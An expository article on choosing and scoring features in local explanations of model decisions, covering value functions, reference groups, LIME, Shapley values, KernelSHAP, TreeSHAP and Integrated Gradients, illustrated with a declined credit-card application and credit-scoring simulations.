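# Choosing which features explain a model's decision: local explanations, information gain and human causal selection

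## Explaining one decision by its features

A machine-learning model is a function that takes a list of input variables, called features, and returns a number, such as the probability that a borrower will default or a score for how favourable a review is. Features might include a missed payment in a credit record or the presence of the word "dreadful" in a review. The decision is the model's output, usually after somebody has set a threshold to sort cases into classes. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of philosophical and psychological research on explanation, uses "decision" in the same loose way, for both classifications and choices of action.

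A local explanation accounts for one such decision, in this case why the model turned down this applicant, whereas a global explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general (*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, 2023). Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that an explanation that holds for a single decision provides no evidence that the model as a whole deserves trust.

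Many local explanations are attributions, which give each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output. Most additive methods try to divide the difference f(x) − f(x′) among the features, where f is the model, x is the input and x′ is the reference input or population with which the method compares x (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). This assumes a fixed set of features, as in loan scoring or review classification. Models that generate text break the assumption because each word they produce becomes part of the input for the next, and *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) warns against interpreting credit assigned to those generated words as if it were about the user's prompt.

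### Scoring and selection

An attribution has to be cut down before it resembles an explanation a person would give. American courts use a proprietary system called COMPAS to predict whether someone will be arrested again after release. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reports that its computation needs more than 130 factors. A complete attribution for one COMPAS score would therefore have more than 130 entries, too many for a judge to read out. A person or a procedure has to score the factors and choose which to report.

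Every explanation by features involves both scoring and selection, even when a method combines them. A method that directly returns a short set of features must still score that set above others by some standard. If a method prints all the scores, the reader still has to select among the features.

Miller likewise divides explanation between people into two processes: finding the causes of an event, and selecting a few of them to tell somebody. He borrows an example from the philosopher N. R. Hanson, in which a man dies on the road. The physician cites haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defective brake and the town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. All four are right about the causes but select different ones. Psychologists call the general practice of naming one or two of an event's many causes as "the" cause *causal selection*. It follows regular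 patterns, and which causes people select depends partly on whether they are rare or break a rule.

Explanation software has mostly used a cruder method. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes an influential 2016 system by Marco Ribeiro and colleagues as showing users the features with the highest positive weights. Selecting features this way assumes that the highest-weighted features are the reason for a decision, and that assumption needs an argument. Miller complains that much of the work on explainable AI has gone into extracting causes, which he thinks is often the easiest part because the causes inside a model are already formalised and open to inspection.

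### A declined application

An invented example shows how much the selection step leaves undecided. A lender offers a premium card. Its model receives two facts about each applicant, whether they missed a payment in the last year (true of 10% of applicants) and whether they have no account with the lender (true of 80%). The two facts are independent. The lender declines an applicant under Rule 1 if both are true, and under Rule 2 if at least one is true.

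| Applicant | Share of applicants | Rule 1 | Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, no account | 8% | decline | decline |
| Missed payment, has an account | 2% | accept | decline |
| No missed payment, no account | 72% | accept | decline |
| No missed payment, has an account | 18% | accept | accept |

Rule 1 therefore rejects 8% of applicants and Rule 2 rejects 82%. Both rules reject an applicant who missed a payment and has no account. She asks why. Is the reason the missed payment or the missing account, and does the answer depend on which rule the lender used?

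"Both" is a true answer under either rule, even though the two rules treat most of the population in opposite ways, so she could not tell from it which rule had decided her case. More access to the model would not help, because everyone can already read each one-line rule and that does not settle which fact to name.

### Used, predictive or causal

"Why did the model decline her?" can also be read as three different questions, and much confusion in the field comes from answering one with evidence about another.

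We can ask which features the model used in its computation. In principle, we can answer this by changing one feature of the input, holding the others fixed and running the model again, for as many combinations as necessary. Both facts in the card example pass this test under both rules. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model used.

One can instead ask which features predict the model's output, but the answer depends on the population as well as the model. If people who live far from a branch seldom hold an account, distance will predict refusals under either rule, although neither rule includes distance. Rudin argues that this happened with COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that the system depended on race. Rudin replies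 that their model approximated the scores without reproducing the calculation, and that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), the analysis behind her reply, found that machine-learning methods could predict COMPAS scores equally well with or without direct knowledge of race. This counts against ProPublica's inference, but it is also indirect evidence, because the formula is secret and both sides had to infer what the system used from what predicts its output.

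Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give a cleaner demonstration in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs included age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed attributions in two ways. The first gave body mass index no credit because it was not an input, while the second gave it some because it correlates with features that were. They call the first method true to the model and the second true to the data, and regard each as correct for its own purpose.

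For a refused borrower, they recommend the attribution that is true to the model. On a large set of peer-to-peer loans, they ranked each applicant's features by each kind of score and set them to the population average one after another, in ranked order. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking that was true to the model. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model that score equals the change that averaging the feature would produce. The experiment still shows that if an explanation names a feature that is only correlated with the ones the model uses, an applicant may work to change that feature without affecting the model's output.

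Finally, one can ask what caused the outcome in the world, meaning the event the model tries to forecast, such as a default or a death. In a standard cautionary example, a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but, as *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) recounts, the hospitals had given asthmatic patients aggressive care that lowered their death rate. An explanation citing asthma as a reason for a low risk score would have been faithful to the model but a terrible basis for sending a patient home. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) locates the error in the users' question. They wanted to know what would happen if they departed from the usual treatment, and a model trained to predict deaths under the usual treatment can't predict that.

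Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, write the causal question as a difference between two averages:

E[Y | do(Xᵢ = +1)] − E[Y | do(Xᵢ = −1)]

Y is the outcome, and "do(Xᵢ = +1)" means that someone sets feature i to one standard deviation above its mean, rather than observing it there. They built small artificial data sets in which they knew the true value of this difference, fitted a predictive model to each, and compared the causal effects with a standard attribution. A feature caused by the outcome received a high attribution, although it had no effect on the outcome. For example, a debt collector's letter is a strong sign of default, but destroying the letter would not undo the default. Conversely, when one feature affected the outcome only through a second feature that the model could also see, almost all the attribution went to the second, although changing the first would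 have changed the outcome considerably.

Attributions can help in a search for causes under favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found that scores true to the data recovered more of the 40 than scores true to the model. But in that simulation influence ran only from genes to response, whereas a real dataset may also contain consequences of the response that could be mistaken for causes. *Feature salience* (2026) states that neither machine-learning models nor attribution methods can ordinarily distinguish a feature that causes the outcome from one that results from it or shares a cause with it, and that human experts must make that judgement.

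Researchers disagree somewhat about how much causal language this leaves. Sarpong and Commey list statements from published papers that they think no standard attribution supports without strong extra assumptions, including that a feature "caused the prediction" and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. These two claims seem to need different evidence, because the second is about the world, while the first is about the model, and anyone with access to the model can experiment on it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates claims about the model from claims about the world, as well as causal claims from correlational ones, and it counts a correctly identified cause inside the model as legitimate. On that view, "the missed payment caused the refusal" is an acceptable claim about Rule 1, while "missed payments cause defaults" would require a study of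 borrowers.

### From rule traces to attributions

Some programs could already explain their conclusions in the 1970s. The expert systems of that decade reasoned with if-then rules taken from specialists. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes how MYCIN, which advised on infectious diseases, could answer "why" and "how" questions by displaying the chain of rules behind a conclusion. It was easy to find out what such a system had used, because the trace of rules recorded it.

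The explanations were still disappointing. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that physicians ignored advice that came without a rationale, and that reciting the rules was a poor one. Some rules existed only to make the program run. Others linked a symptom to a diagnosis but omitted the medical knowledge that connected them. William Swartout and Johanna Moore, who worked on a later generation of these systems, called the underlying mistake the "recap as explanation" myth.

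Learned models could not be explained even by a recap of their rules, because a network with millions of internal values contains no rules written by an expert. Researchers turned to attribution instead. Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko introduced the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint payoff among players, to model explanation in 2010 and 2014. Attribution became routine with LIME in 2016, which fits a simple model around one decision, and SHAP in 2017, which builds on Shapley values. These methods revived the scoring of features with far better mathematics than the expert systems had, but selection got much less attention.

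Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) argued in *Explainable AI: Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* that researchers were building explanations by their own intuitions about what a good explanation is, and ignoring decades of research on how people select one or two causes from many. They reviewed the reading list of a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 papers on the topic, 11 cited no research on how humans explain, and one presented an algorithm based on such research. Of the 14 papers that presented something to evaluate, four included a study of human behaviour to test it.

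The authors rightly called this a light scan. Later papers have made its findings sound harsher than they were. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite it as finding no paper that used social science, and Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, cite it as finding no tests with people. In their own, much larger count, Suh and colleagues found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, tested an explanation method with human participants. They searched only titles and abstracts for certain phrases, so they must have missed some user studies, but they note that even a tenfold error would leave the share at 7%.

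Testing explanations on people is different from learning how people explain. Ribeiro's group ran several human experiments for its 2016 work but still scored zero for use of social science in the 2017 scan, because it had worked out for itself what its users wanted. Miller and colleagues praised the work but doubted that many other researchers would make the same effort.

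## What a feature is compared against

To score the missed payment, a method has to compare the applicant's case with one in which the missed payment plays no part. Deleting the entry doesn't produce such a case, because the card model needs two facts and returns nothing if it gets only one.

The obvious ways around this have drawbacks. A researcher could train a second model without the feature, as some early work did for every subset of features, but the comparison would then describe several models when the applicant asked about one. A researcher could also enter a code for "missing", but Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, point out that this sends the record down branches a tree model learned from incomplete files, which may be unusual in other ways. Most methods therefore keep the model as it is and substitute a value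 taken from a reference.

### The value function

The rule for filling in missing features is called a value function, written v(S). It gives the output assigned to the applicant when only the features in the subset S are known. This is the model's actual output when all features are known and a baseline when none are, and the explanation has to account for the difference between the two. Sarpong and Commey say v is often the most consequential modelling choice in attribution based on Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on v over all the orders in which features could be added.

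*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists three common ways to remove a feature, and each gives a different v. Here, x is the input being explained, x_S is its known values, and S̄ is the set of features not in S.

**Fixed reference:** v(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄)

**Interventional:** v(S) = E[f(x_S, R_S̄)], with R drawn at random from a reference population

**Conditional:** v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The first fills in every missing value from one chosen record r. The second copies the applicant's known values onto many records from the population, runs the model on each and averages the outputs. The third keeps only the records that match the applicant on every known feature and averages the model's outputs over them.

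Other authors call these forms baseline, marginal and observational. The word "interventional" comes from causal inference, because setting features to chosen values amounts to intervening on them, as *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) explains. Readers can't tell from the name SHAP which form was used. Its inventors defined it with the conditional average, but found that average hard to compute and approximated it with the interventional one. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) blame this for much of the later confusion.

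### The declined card application

The output is 1 for a refusal and 0 for an acceptance. The applicant missed a payment and has no account. The fixed reference is a person who has not missed a payment and has an account, and the population is all the lender's applicants.

| Facts known | Rule 1, fixed reference | Rule 1, population | Rule 2, fixed reference | Rule 2, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
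| Neither | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Missed payment | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| No account | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The population figures under Rule 1 follow from how common each fact is among applicants. If we know only about the missed payment, the lender will refuse her if she also has no account, which is true of 80% of applicants, so v is 0.8. If we know only that she has no account, refusal depends on a missed payment, which has a probability of 10%, so v is 0.1. Under Rule 2 either fact is enough for refusal, so v is 1 once we know one of them.

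The two facts play identical roles in Rule 1, and they get equal credit under the fixed reference because neither alone changes the output. When the comparison is with the population, learning of the missed payment raises v from 0.08 to 0.8, while learning of the missing account raises it only to 0.1. This difference comes entirely from how common each fact is among other applicants.

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, consider this a defect. They describe a model that hires a mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter, which is Rule 1 with different labels. They object that several methods give the two features unequal credit merely because one is rarer. Janzing and colleagues take the other side in a dispute over a similar example, a sum of two features. They argue that a value far from its average contributes more to an output's distance from the average, and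 that a value exactly at its average contributes nothing. Each position is reasonable for a different question. Equal credit is what somebody needs when checking whether the rule itself favours one fact, but somebody asking what set this applicant apart from the rest has a reason to prefer the rare fact.

A fixed reference also involves an arbitrary choice. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that a record of all zeros is common and that a suitable reference is hard to find. Suppose the lender's database stores "has an account" as 1 and "no account" as 0. The all-zero record then describes somebody who paid on time and has no account. With that person as the reference, the missed payment explains the whole refusal under Rule 1. If the database stored "no account" as 1 instead, the missed payment and the lack of an account would get equal credit.

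### When the two averages disagree

The interventional and conditional forms agree in the card example because the two facts are independent. An applicant who missed a payment is just as likely to have an account as one who didn't. Most real features are related, so the two forms usually give different values of v.

Janzing and colleagues show how much the interventional and conditional forms can differ, using a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. Both features are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match. For an input where both are 1, the output is 1, compared with an average output of 0.5. When only the second feature is known, the interventional form draws the first feature from the whole population, where half the values are 1, so v stays at 0.5. The conditional form keeps only records whose second feature is 1. The first feature is also 1 in all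 of these, so v rises to 1. The conditional form therefore gives the ignored feature a Shapley value of 0.25, half of the 0.5 to be divided between the two features.

This matters when someone uses an attribution to look for discrimination. In another of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model hires every man and no woman. Half of the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men who don't, and 10% are women who don't. For a man who lifts well, the conditional form divides the credit equally between sex and lifting, although the model ignores lifting. A reader of that explanation would think sex accounts for only half of the decision, when it accounts for all of it.

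This also happens with real data. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) fitted a linear model of disease progression to the records of 442 diabetes patients. The fitting procedure dropped seven of the ten features, but the conditional form still gave all seven some credit.

The conditional form is still useful because it gives the attributions that Chen and colleagues called true to the data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) relates it to the search for proxies. If a lender's model uses postcode, and postcode is closely correlated with race, an auditor may well want race to receive credit even though it was never an input.

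The conditional form is hard to estimate, however, because the number of matching records falls quickly as more features become known. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the extreme case of a patient whose every measurement is unique in the data. Conditioning on any single feature then leaves only that patient, so v immediately reaches the final output and all the features get equal credit, regardless of how the model uses them. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data was enough to produce this result. Counting near matches as matches makes the scores less fragile, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be, and they found no clear way to decide that.

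Conditional Shapley values also depend on which features are counted. Kumar and colleagues work through a case in which one feature is an exact copy of another. Listing the copy separately changes the values of all the features, including the one unrelated to the copy. Two auditors could therefore publish different figures for what is in effect the same model if only one of them listed the duplicate column.

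### Inputs that could not occur

The interventional form avoids crediting unused features, but it does so by running the model on inputs that combine some of the case's own values with values drawn from the population. In Janzing's example, it combines a first feature of 0 with a second feature of 1, a pair that never occurs. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three inputs, where the third is the product of the first two. Fixing the first two and drawing the third from the population almost always gives a third value that isn't their product. A credit file has the same structure when it lists a card's limit, its balance and the fraction of the limit in use.

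A model was not trained on such inputs, so its output for them can be arbitrary. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier and a method that removes pixels by turning them black, which produces speckled pictures. If the classifier happens to label speckled pictures "dog", this will affect the explanation of an ordinary photograph of a dog.

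Someone can also exploit this weakness. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Dylan Slack's group, which built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs. The models behaved differently on the hybrids that a popular SHAP program generates, so the explanations made them look fair.

Janzing and colleagues defend the interventional form by distinguishing a person's real characteristics from the values entered into the program. A person's income and debts may be correlated, but anyone can change the income entry without changing the debt entry. The effect on the output is a property of the program, so measuring it requires no theory of how income and debt are related outside the computer, only the assumption that the inputs determine the output.

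That argument shows what the interventional form measures and gives a good reason to prefer it for finding out which features the model used. But it doesn't make the model's behaviour on impossible records relevant to a decision about a record that could occur. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional form, says that outputs for such impossible records have little practical relevance. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional forms a catch-22.

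Sudjianto and Burakov avoid some of the damage by swapping limit, balance and utilisation (the fraction of the limit in use) as a single block, which keeps the three values consistent with each other in every hybrid record. They did not check whether the blocks fit together plausibly, so a hybrid might still combine a very short credit history with an unlikely number of loans, for example. The problem doesn't arise in the card example because all four combinations of the two facts occur among real applicants.

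### The reference as the other half of a "why" question

Miller's survey reports that everyday explanations answer questions of the form "why P rather than Q?", where Q is an alternative that did not happen. Merrick and Taly propose treating the reference in an attribution as this Q. They also propose that whoever wants the explanation should choose it deliberately, whereas earlier methods left it as a technical setting. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it only with essays that got an A−, the next grade up.

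They also prove that an interventional attribution against a population is the average of the attributions against its individual members, which explains the population figures for the card. Under Rule 1, if the applicant is compared with somebody who also missed a payment but has an account, only the account differs, so her lack of an account is the whole reason. If she is compared with somebody who has no account either but paid on time, the missed payment is the whole reason. The second kind of person makes up 72% of applicants and the first kind 2%, so the average gives far more weight to the missed payment. Sarpong and Commey find the same reversal with the product of two features, where changing the reference from (0, 0) to (1, 0) moves the credit from an even split to the second feature alone. They regard both answers as valid, for different comparisons.

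When the reference is the average over the whole population, the applicant is in effect asking why she got 1 rather than 0.08, an output no applicant ever gets. Kumar and colleagues object more generally that the average output may not correspond to any case, so nobody could have expected it.

An average can also hide differences among the individual comparisons. Merrick and Taly explained a forecast of 210 bicycle rentals for one hour. The hour of the day received an average credit of only 3 rentals because its positive and negative contributions nearly cancelled, but it was the largest contributor in more than 60% of the comparisons.

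Irrelevant references can also give too much credit to a feature whose value is ordinary. An older method creates references by drawing each feature's value uniformly from its whole range. When Merrick and Taly used it to explain why a model thought a well-educated person was unlikely to earn over $50,000, almost all the credit went to capital gains. The person had no capital gains, like over 90% of the people in the data, but nearly every reference drawn this way had some.

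Because the alternative to being declined is being accepted, it is natural to compare a declined applicant with people the lender accepted. Under Rule 1, this makes the earlier result clearer. The starting value falls from 0.08 to 0, knowing that she missed a payment raises it to about 0.78, and knowing that she has no account raises it only to about 0.02. Under Rule 2, the two facts tie, because every accepted person paid on time and has an account, so the figures match those for the fixed reference.

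Merrick and Taly tried the same change on a model trained on loans from the company Lending Club. The model gave a high-income borrower a default score of 0.28, too high for approval. Compared with all applicants, the borrower's credit score, income and ratio of debt to income each received a contribution of 0.00. Compared with accepted applicants, each received between 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts ranked first both times, so changing the reference would not have altered an explanation that gave only the top reason, but it would have added three entries to a longer list.

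### One applicant and two groups who passed

"People who passed" can still be defined in different ways, and Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much the choice matters. American lenders must be able to give reasons for a refusal, and the official guidance that Sudjianto and Burakov cite mentions comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score as one of several methods.

They simulated credit-bureau files so that they would know every applicant's true risk. Three hidden traits (financial stress, credit maturity and appetite for new credit) generated six blocks of characteristics, including delinquency (late payments) and revolving credit (card-like borrowing up to a limit). They ran the simulation five times, with 300,000 records per run. In each run, they trained a model made of many decision trees to predict default, declined the riskiest 20% and explained 400 of the refusals.

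Each explanation compared the declined applicant with 50 people whose estimated risk was at or just under the cutoff. It used the fixed-reference form of v for each of the 50 and averaged the results. Only the method of picking the 50 varied. One method sampled them at random from that risk range. The other took the people in the range whom the model's trees most often sorted into the same final branch as the applicant, which favours people with similar records.

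The applicant below had a payment more than 90 days late and was using 53% of a $30,809 limit. The contributions are in log odds of default, so a gap of 1.76 means her predicted odds were nearly six times those of the comparison group.

| | Applicant | Random near-passers | Similar near-passers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of limit in use | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Average number of accounts 30+ days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
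| Average number of accounts 90+ days late | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Contribution of delinquency | | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Contribution of revolving credit | | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Total gap | | 1.76 | 1.75 |

Her file and the model are the same in both columns; only the comparison group differs. When she is compared with the random group, delinquency is the leading reason, and its contribution is larger than the total because other parts of her file count in her favour. Revolving credit contributes almost nothing, since the group uses as much of its credit as she does. Everyone in the similar group also has a late payment, so she differs from them much less on delinquency. But they use far less of their credit than she does, so revolving credit becomes the leading reason.

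Sudjianto and Burakov picked this applicant because the change was unusually large. Across all the explained refusals, switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32%. The most common switch was from delinquency to revolving credit, for 11% of applicants, while 5% switched the other way. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, with the reference group fixed, changed the leading reason for only about 7%, so errors in the model affected the stated reason much less than the choice of reference group did.

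The figure of a third is specific to this simulation, whose designers set how strongly the characteristics are correlated. Another lender's files could give a higher or lower figure. In general, the more closely the comparison group matches the applicant on a characteristic, the less of the decision an explanation can attribute to that characteristic, and if the match is exact, it can attribute none.

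Both sets of contributions account for the gap in her score, so the arithmetic doesn't show which is better. Comparing her with the random group explains why the lender refused her when it accepts most people near the cutoff. The comparison with the similar group explains why it refused her when it accepts other people with late payments. This second explanation may be more useful to her, even though the late payment comes only second in it, because she can pay down a balance but can't undo a late payment.

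## Scoring features by local linear models and Shapley values

Once a method has a reference, it can run the model on altered versions of an applicant's record and see which ones the lender would still refuse. It then reduces those outputs to one number for each feature. LIME fits a linear model to the outputs and reports its coefficients. Shapley values average the change in output when a feature becomes known. Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks, adds up the model's slopes along the path from the reference to the input. Even though the card model has only two features, these procedures give different answers about which one matters more.

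### LIME

The name is short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed the method for models too complicated to describe as a whole, on the assumption that such a model may be close to linear around a single input. For a film review that a classifier has labelled negative, it works as follows:

1. Represent the review as a list of ones, with an entry for each distinct word. Changing an entry to zero deletes the word.
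2. Make several thousand altered copies by deleting random selections of words.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of "negative".
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Pick at most K words and fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the recorded probabilities from the presence of those words. The coefficients are the scores.

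The regression looks for the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is an altered copy, z′ is its list of zeros and ones, and D is the distance between z and the original review x. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To pick the K words, LIME uses Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits the model on the remaining words by least squares. LIME therefore selects the words, but the user sets K. Ribeiro and colleagues used a constant K and left a better rule to later work.

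The LIME paper's most persuasive example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that the accuracy figure didn't, because it listed the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

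LIME's running time is the number of altered copies multiplied by the time the model takes to process one. With 5,000 copies on a 2016 laptop, explaining one prediction took under three seconds for a forest of 1,000 decision trees and about ten minutes for an image network. LIME is also limited to explanations that its simplified input can express. If a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no list of image patches can explain why, because the colour is in all of them.

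Suppose LIME draws its altered records for the card applicant from the lender's applicants and weights them all equally. An entry of one now means that a record shares her value for that feature. Since the two facts are independent, each regression coefficient is the difference between two refusal rates. Under Rule 1, the lender refuses 80% of applicants who missed a payment and none of the others, so the missed payment scores 0.8. It refuses 10% of those without an account and none of those with one, so the missing account scores 0.1. Under Rule 2, the lender refuses everyone who missed a payment and 80% of the others, so the missed payment scores 0.2. It refuses everyone without an account and 10% of those with one, so the missing account scores 0.9 and becomes the leading reason.

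Suppose instead that we count only records that differ from hers in at most one feature. These are her own record, one with a clean payment history, and one with an account. Rule 1 refuses only her own, so either change takes the output from 1 to 0, and both facts score 1. Rule 2 refuses all three, so the output never changes and both facts score 0.

The zeros correctly describe what single changes would do, but they give an applicant no reason for her refusal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, make this criticism of LIME, because nothing guarantees that its samples reach beyond a flat region around the input.

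The kernel width determines how much weight distant samples get. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows mathematically that a wide enough kernel gives every sample the same weight, and that a coefficient can change sign as the width varies. Two analysts using different widths on the same model and data could therefore disagree about whether a feature contributed to the refusal or counted in the applicant's favour. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) finds that with many samples LIME gives a coefficient near zero to features that don't influence the prediction, but that the size of the other coefficients depends on the width in a complicated way. It advises against taking those sizes too seriously.

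### Shapley values

Shapley values don't require a neighbourhood. Revealing a feature changes v by an amount that depends on which other features are already known, so the method averages this change over all the orders in which the features can be revealed.

The card model has two features, so they can be revealed in two orders. Under Rule 1, with the population as reference, revealing the missed payment first raises v from 0.08 to 0.8, a gain of 0.72. Revealing it second raises v from 0.1 to 1, a gain of 0.9, so its score is the average, 0.81. Revealing the missing account raises v by 0.02 if it comes first and by 0.2 if it comes second, for a score of 0.11. Under Rule 2, whichever fact comes first raises v by 0.18 and the second adds nothing, so each scores 0.09. These scores are low because v starts at 0.82, the share of applicants Rule 2 refuses, and can rise by only 0.18.

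With the fixed reference, the two rules give the same scores because each fact's gain averages 0.5 under both. Under Rule 1, the first fact gains 0 and the second gains 1, and under Rule 2 these gains are reversed.

For M features, which together form the set N, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of N that leaves out feature i. The second bracket is the gain from adding i to S, and the fraction is the share of the M! feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

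The usual argument for this formula is that no other has certain desirable properties. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 axioms require that the scores add up to the whole amount to be divided, that interchangeable features score the same, that a feature which never changes v scores zero, and that each feature's score for the sum of two models equals the sum of its scores for the two. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and restated the argument with three properties. Local accuracy means that the scores plus the baseline equal the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input scores zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whichever other features are known, its score does not fall. They proved that among additive attributions only Shapley values have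 all three properties.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) show in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* that an older method violates consistency. Their first model gives a disease risk of 80 to patients with both a fever and a cough and 0 to everyone else, and the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The older method follows a patient down the decision tree and credits each symptom with the change in average risk where the tree tests for it. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives the cough 40 of the 60 points above the average. A second model adds 10 points for anyone with a cough, and its tree tests for cough first instead of fever. The cough now matters more, but its credit under the older method falls to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

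The same paper reports a small test of whether people find the scores natural. Thirty-four online participants saw the first model's tree and divided the 60 points between fever and cough. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. However, both symptoms were equally frequent in that tree, so the test does not show how people would divide credit between a rare fact and a common one, as in the card example.

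The uniqueness theorem fixes the scores only after somebody has chosen v. Under Rule 1, the scores that satisfy every axiom are 0.81 and 0.11 for the population reference, and 0.5 and 0.5 for the fixed one.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

A direct calculation needs v for all 2^M subsets, which is over a million with 20 features. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP makes this more manageable by turning the problem into a regression like LIME's. Each subset is one observation, described by zeros and ones, and the regression predicts v from them with the weights

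w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty subset and the full one, which forces the fitted model to match the baseline and the actual output exactly. Very small and very large subsets weigh most in between. With ten features, a subset of one weighs 70 times as much as a subset of five. LIME's kernel, by contrast, favours only the subsets close to the complete input, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that this changes how the features share credit for non-linear effects.

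For the card under Rule 1, the regression is small enough to solve by hand. With the population reference, the missed payment alone raises v by 0.72 and the missing account alone raises it by 0.02, for a total of 0.74. The two scores must add up to 0.92, the difference between the baseline of 0.08 and the output of 1. Both single-feature subsets have the same weight, so the best fit divides the remaining 0.18 equally, adding 0.09 to each increase. This gives scores of 0.81 and 0.11, as before.

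Solving the complete regression takes on the order of 2^M + M³ operations, so for larger M the software samples subsets and the scores become estimates. With a population reference, every sampled subset also needs many model runs, so a thousand subsets and a hundred reference records require 100,000 runs. Much recent work tries to use these runs more efficiently. *ShapleyOG* (2026) describes two tricks that many estimators share: evaluating every sampled subset together with its complement, and favouring very small and very large subsets.

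For decision trees, TreeSHAP avoids sampling. Rule 1 can be written as a tree that splits first on the missed payment and then, if there was one, on the account. The calculation follows the applicant's branch if the feature at a split is known; otherwise it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. If only the missing account is known, the missed-payment branch gets a weight of 0.1 and ends in refusal, which gives the value of v found earlier.

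Repeating this for every subset would take time proportional to T × L × 2^M, for T trees with at most L leaves each. TreeSHAP goes down each tree once for all subsets together. At every branch, it tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would go that way, because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. This reduces the time to T × L × D², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Lundberg and colleagues explained one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds.

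### Integrated Gradients

Neither shortcut helps much with a neural network that reads 10,000 pixels, where trying even one order of the features takes 10,000 model runs. Sundararajan and colleagues used the network's gradients instead, meaning the rate at which its output changes as each input changes slightly. Their formula for feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

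As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x. The integral averages the slope for feature i along that line, and the formula multiplies this average by the feature's change from x′ to x.

The slope at the input alone can miss a feature's contribution. For example, suppose a function of one variable rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its slope is 0, so the feature would get no credit even though it produced the entire output. Along the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives the correct total of 1.

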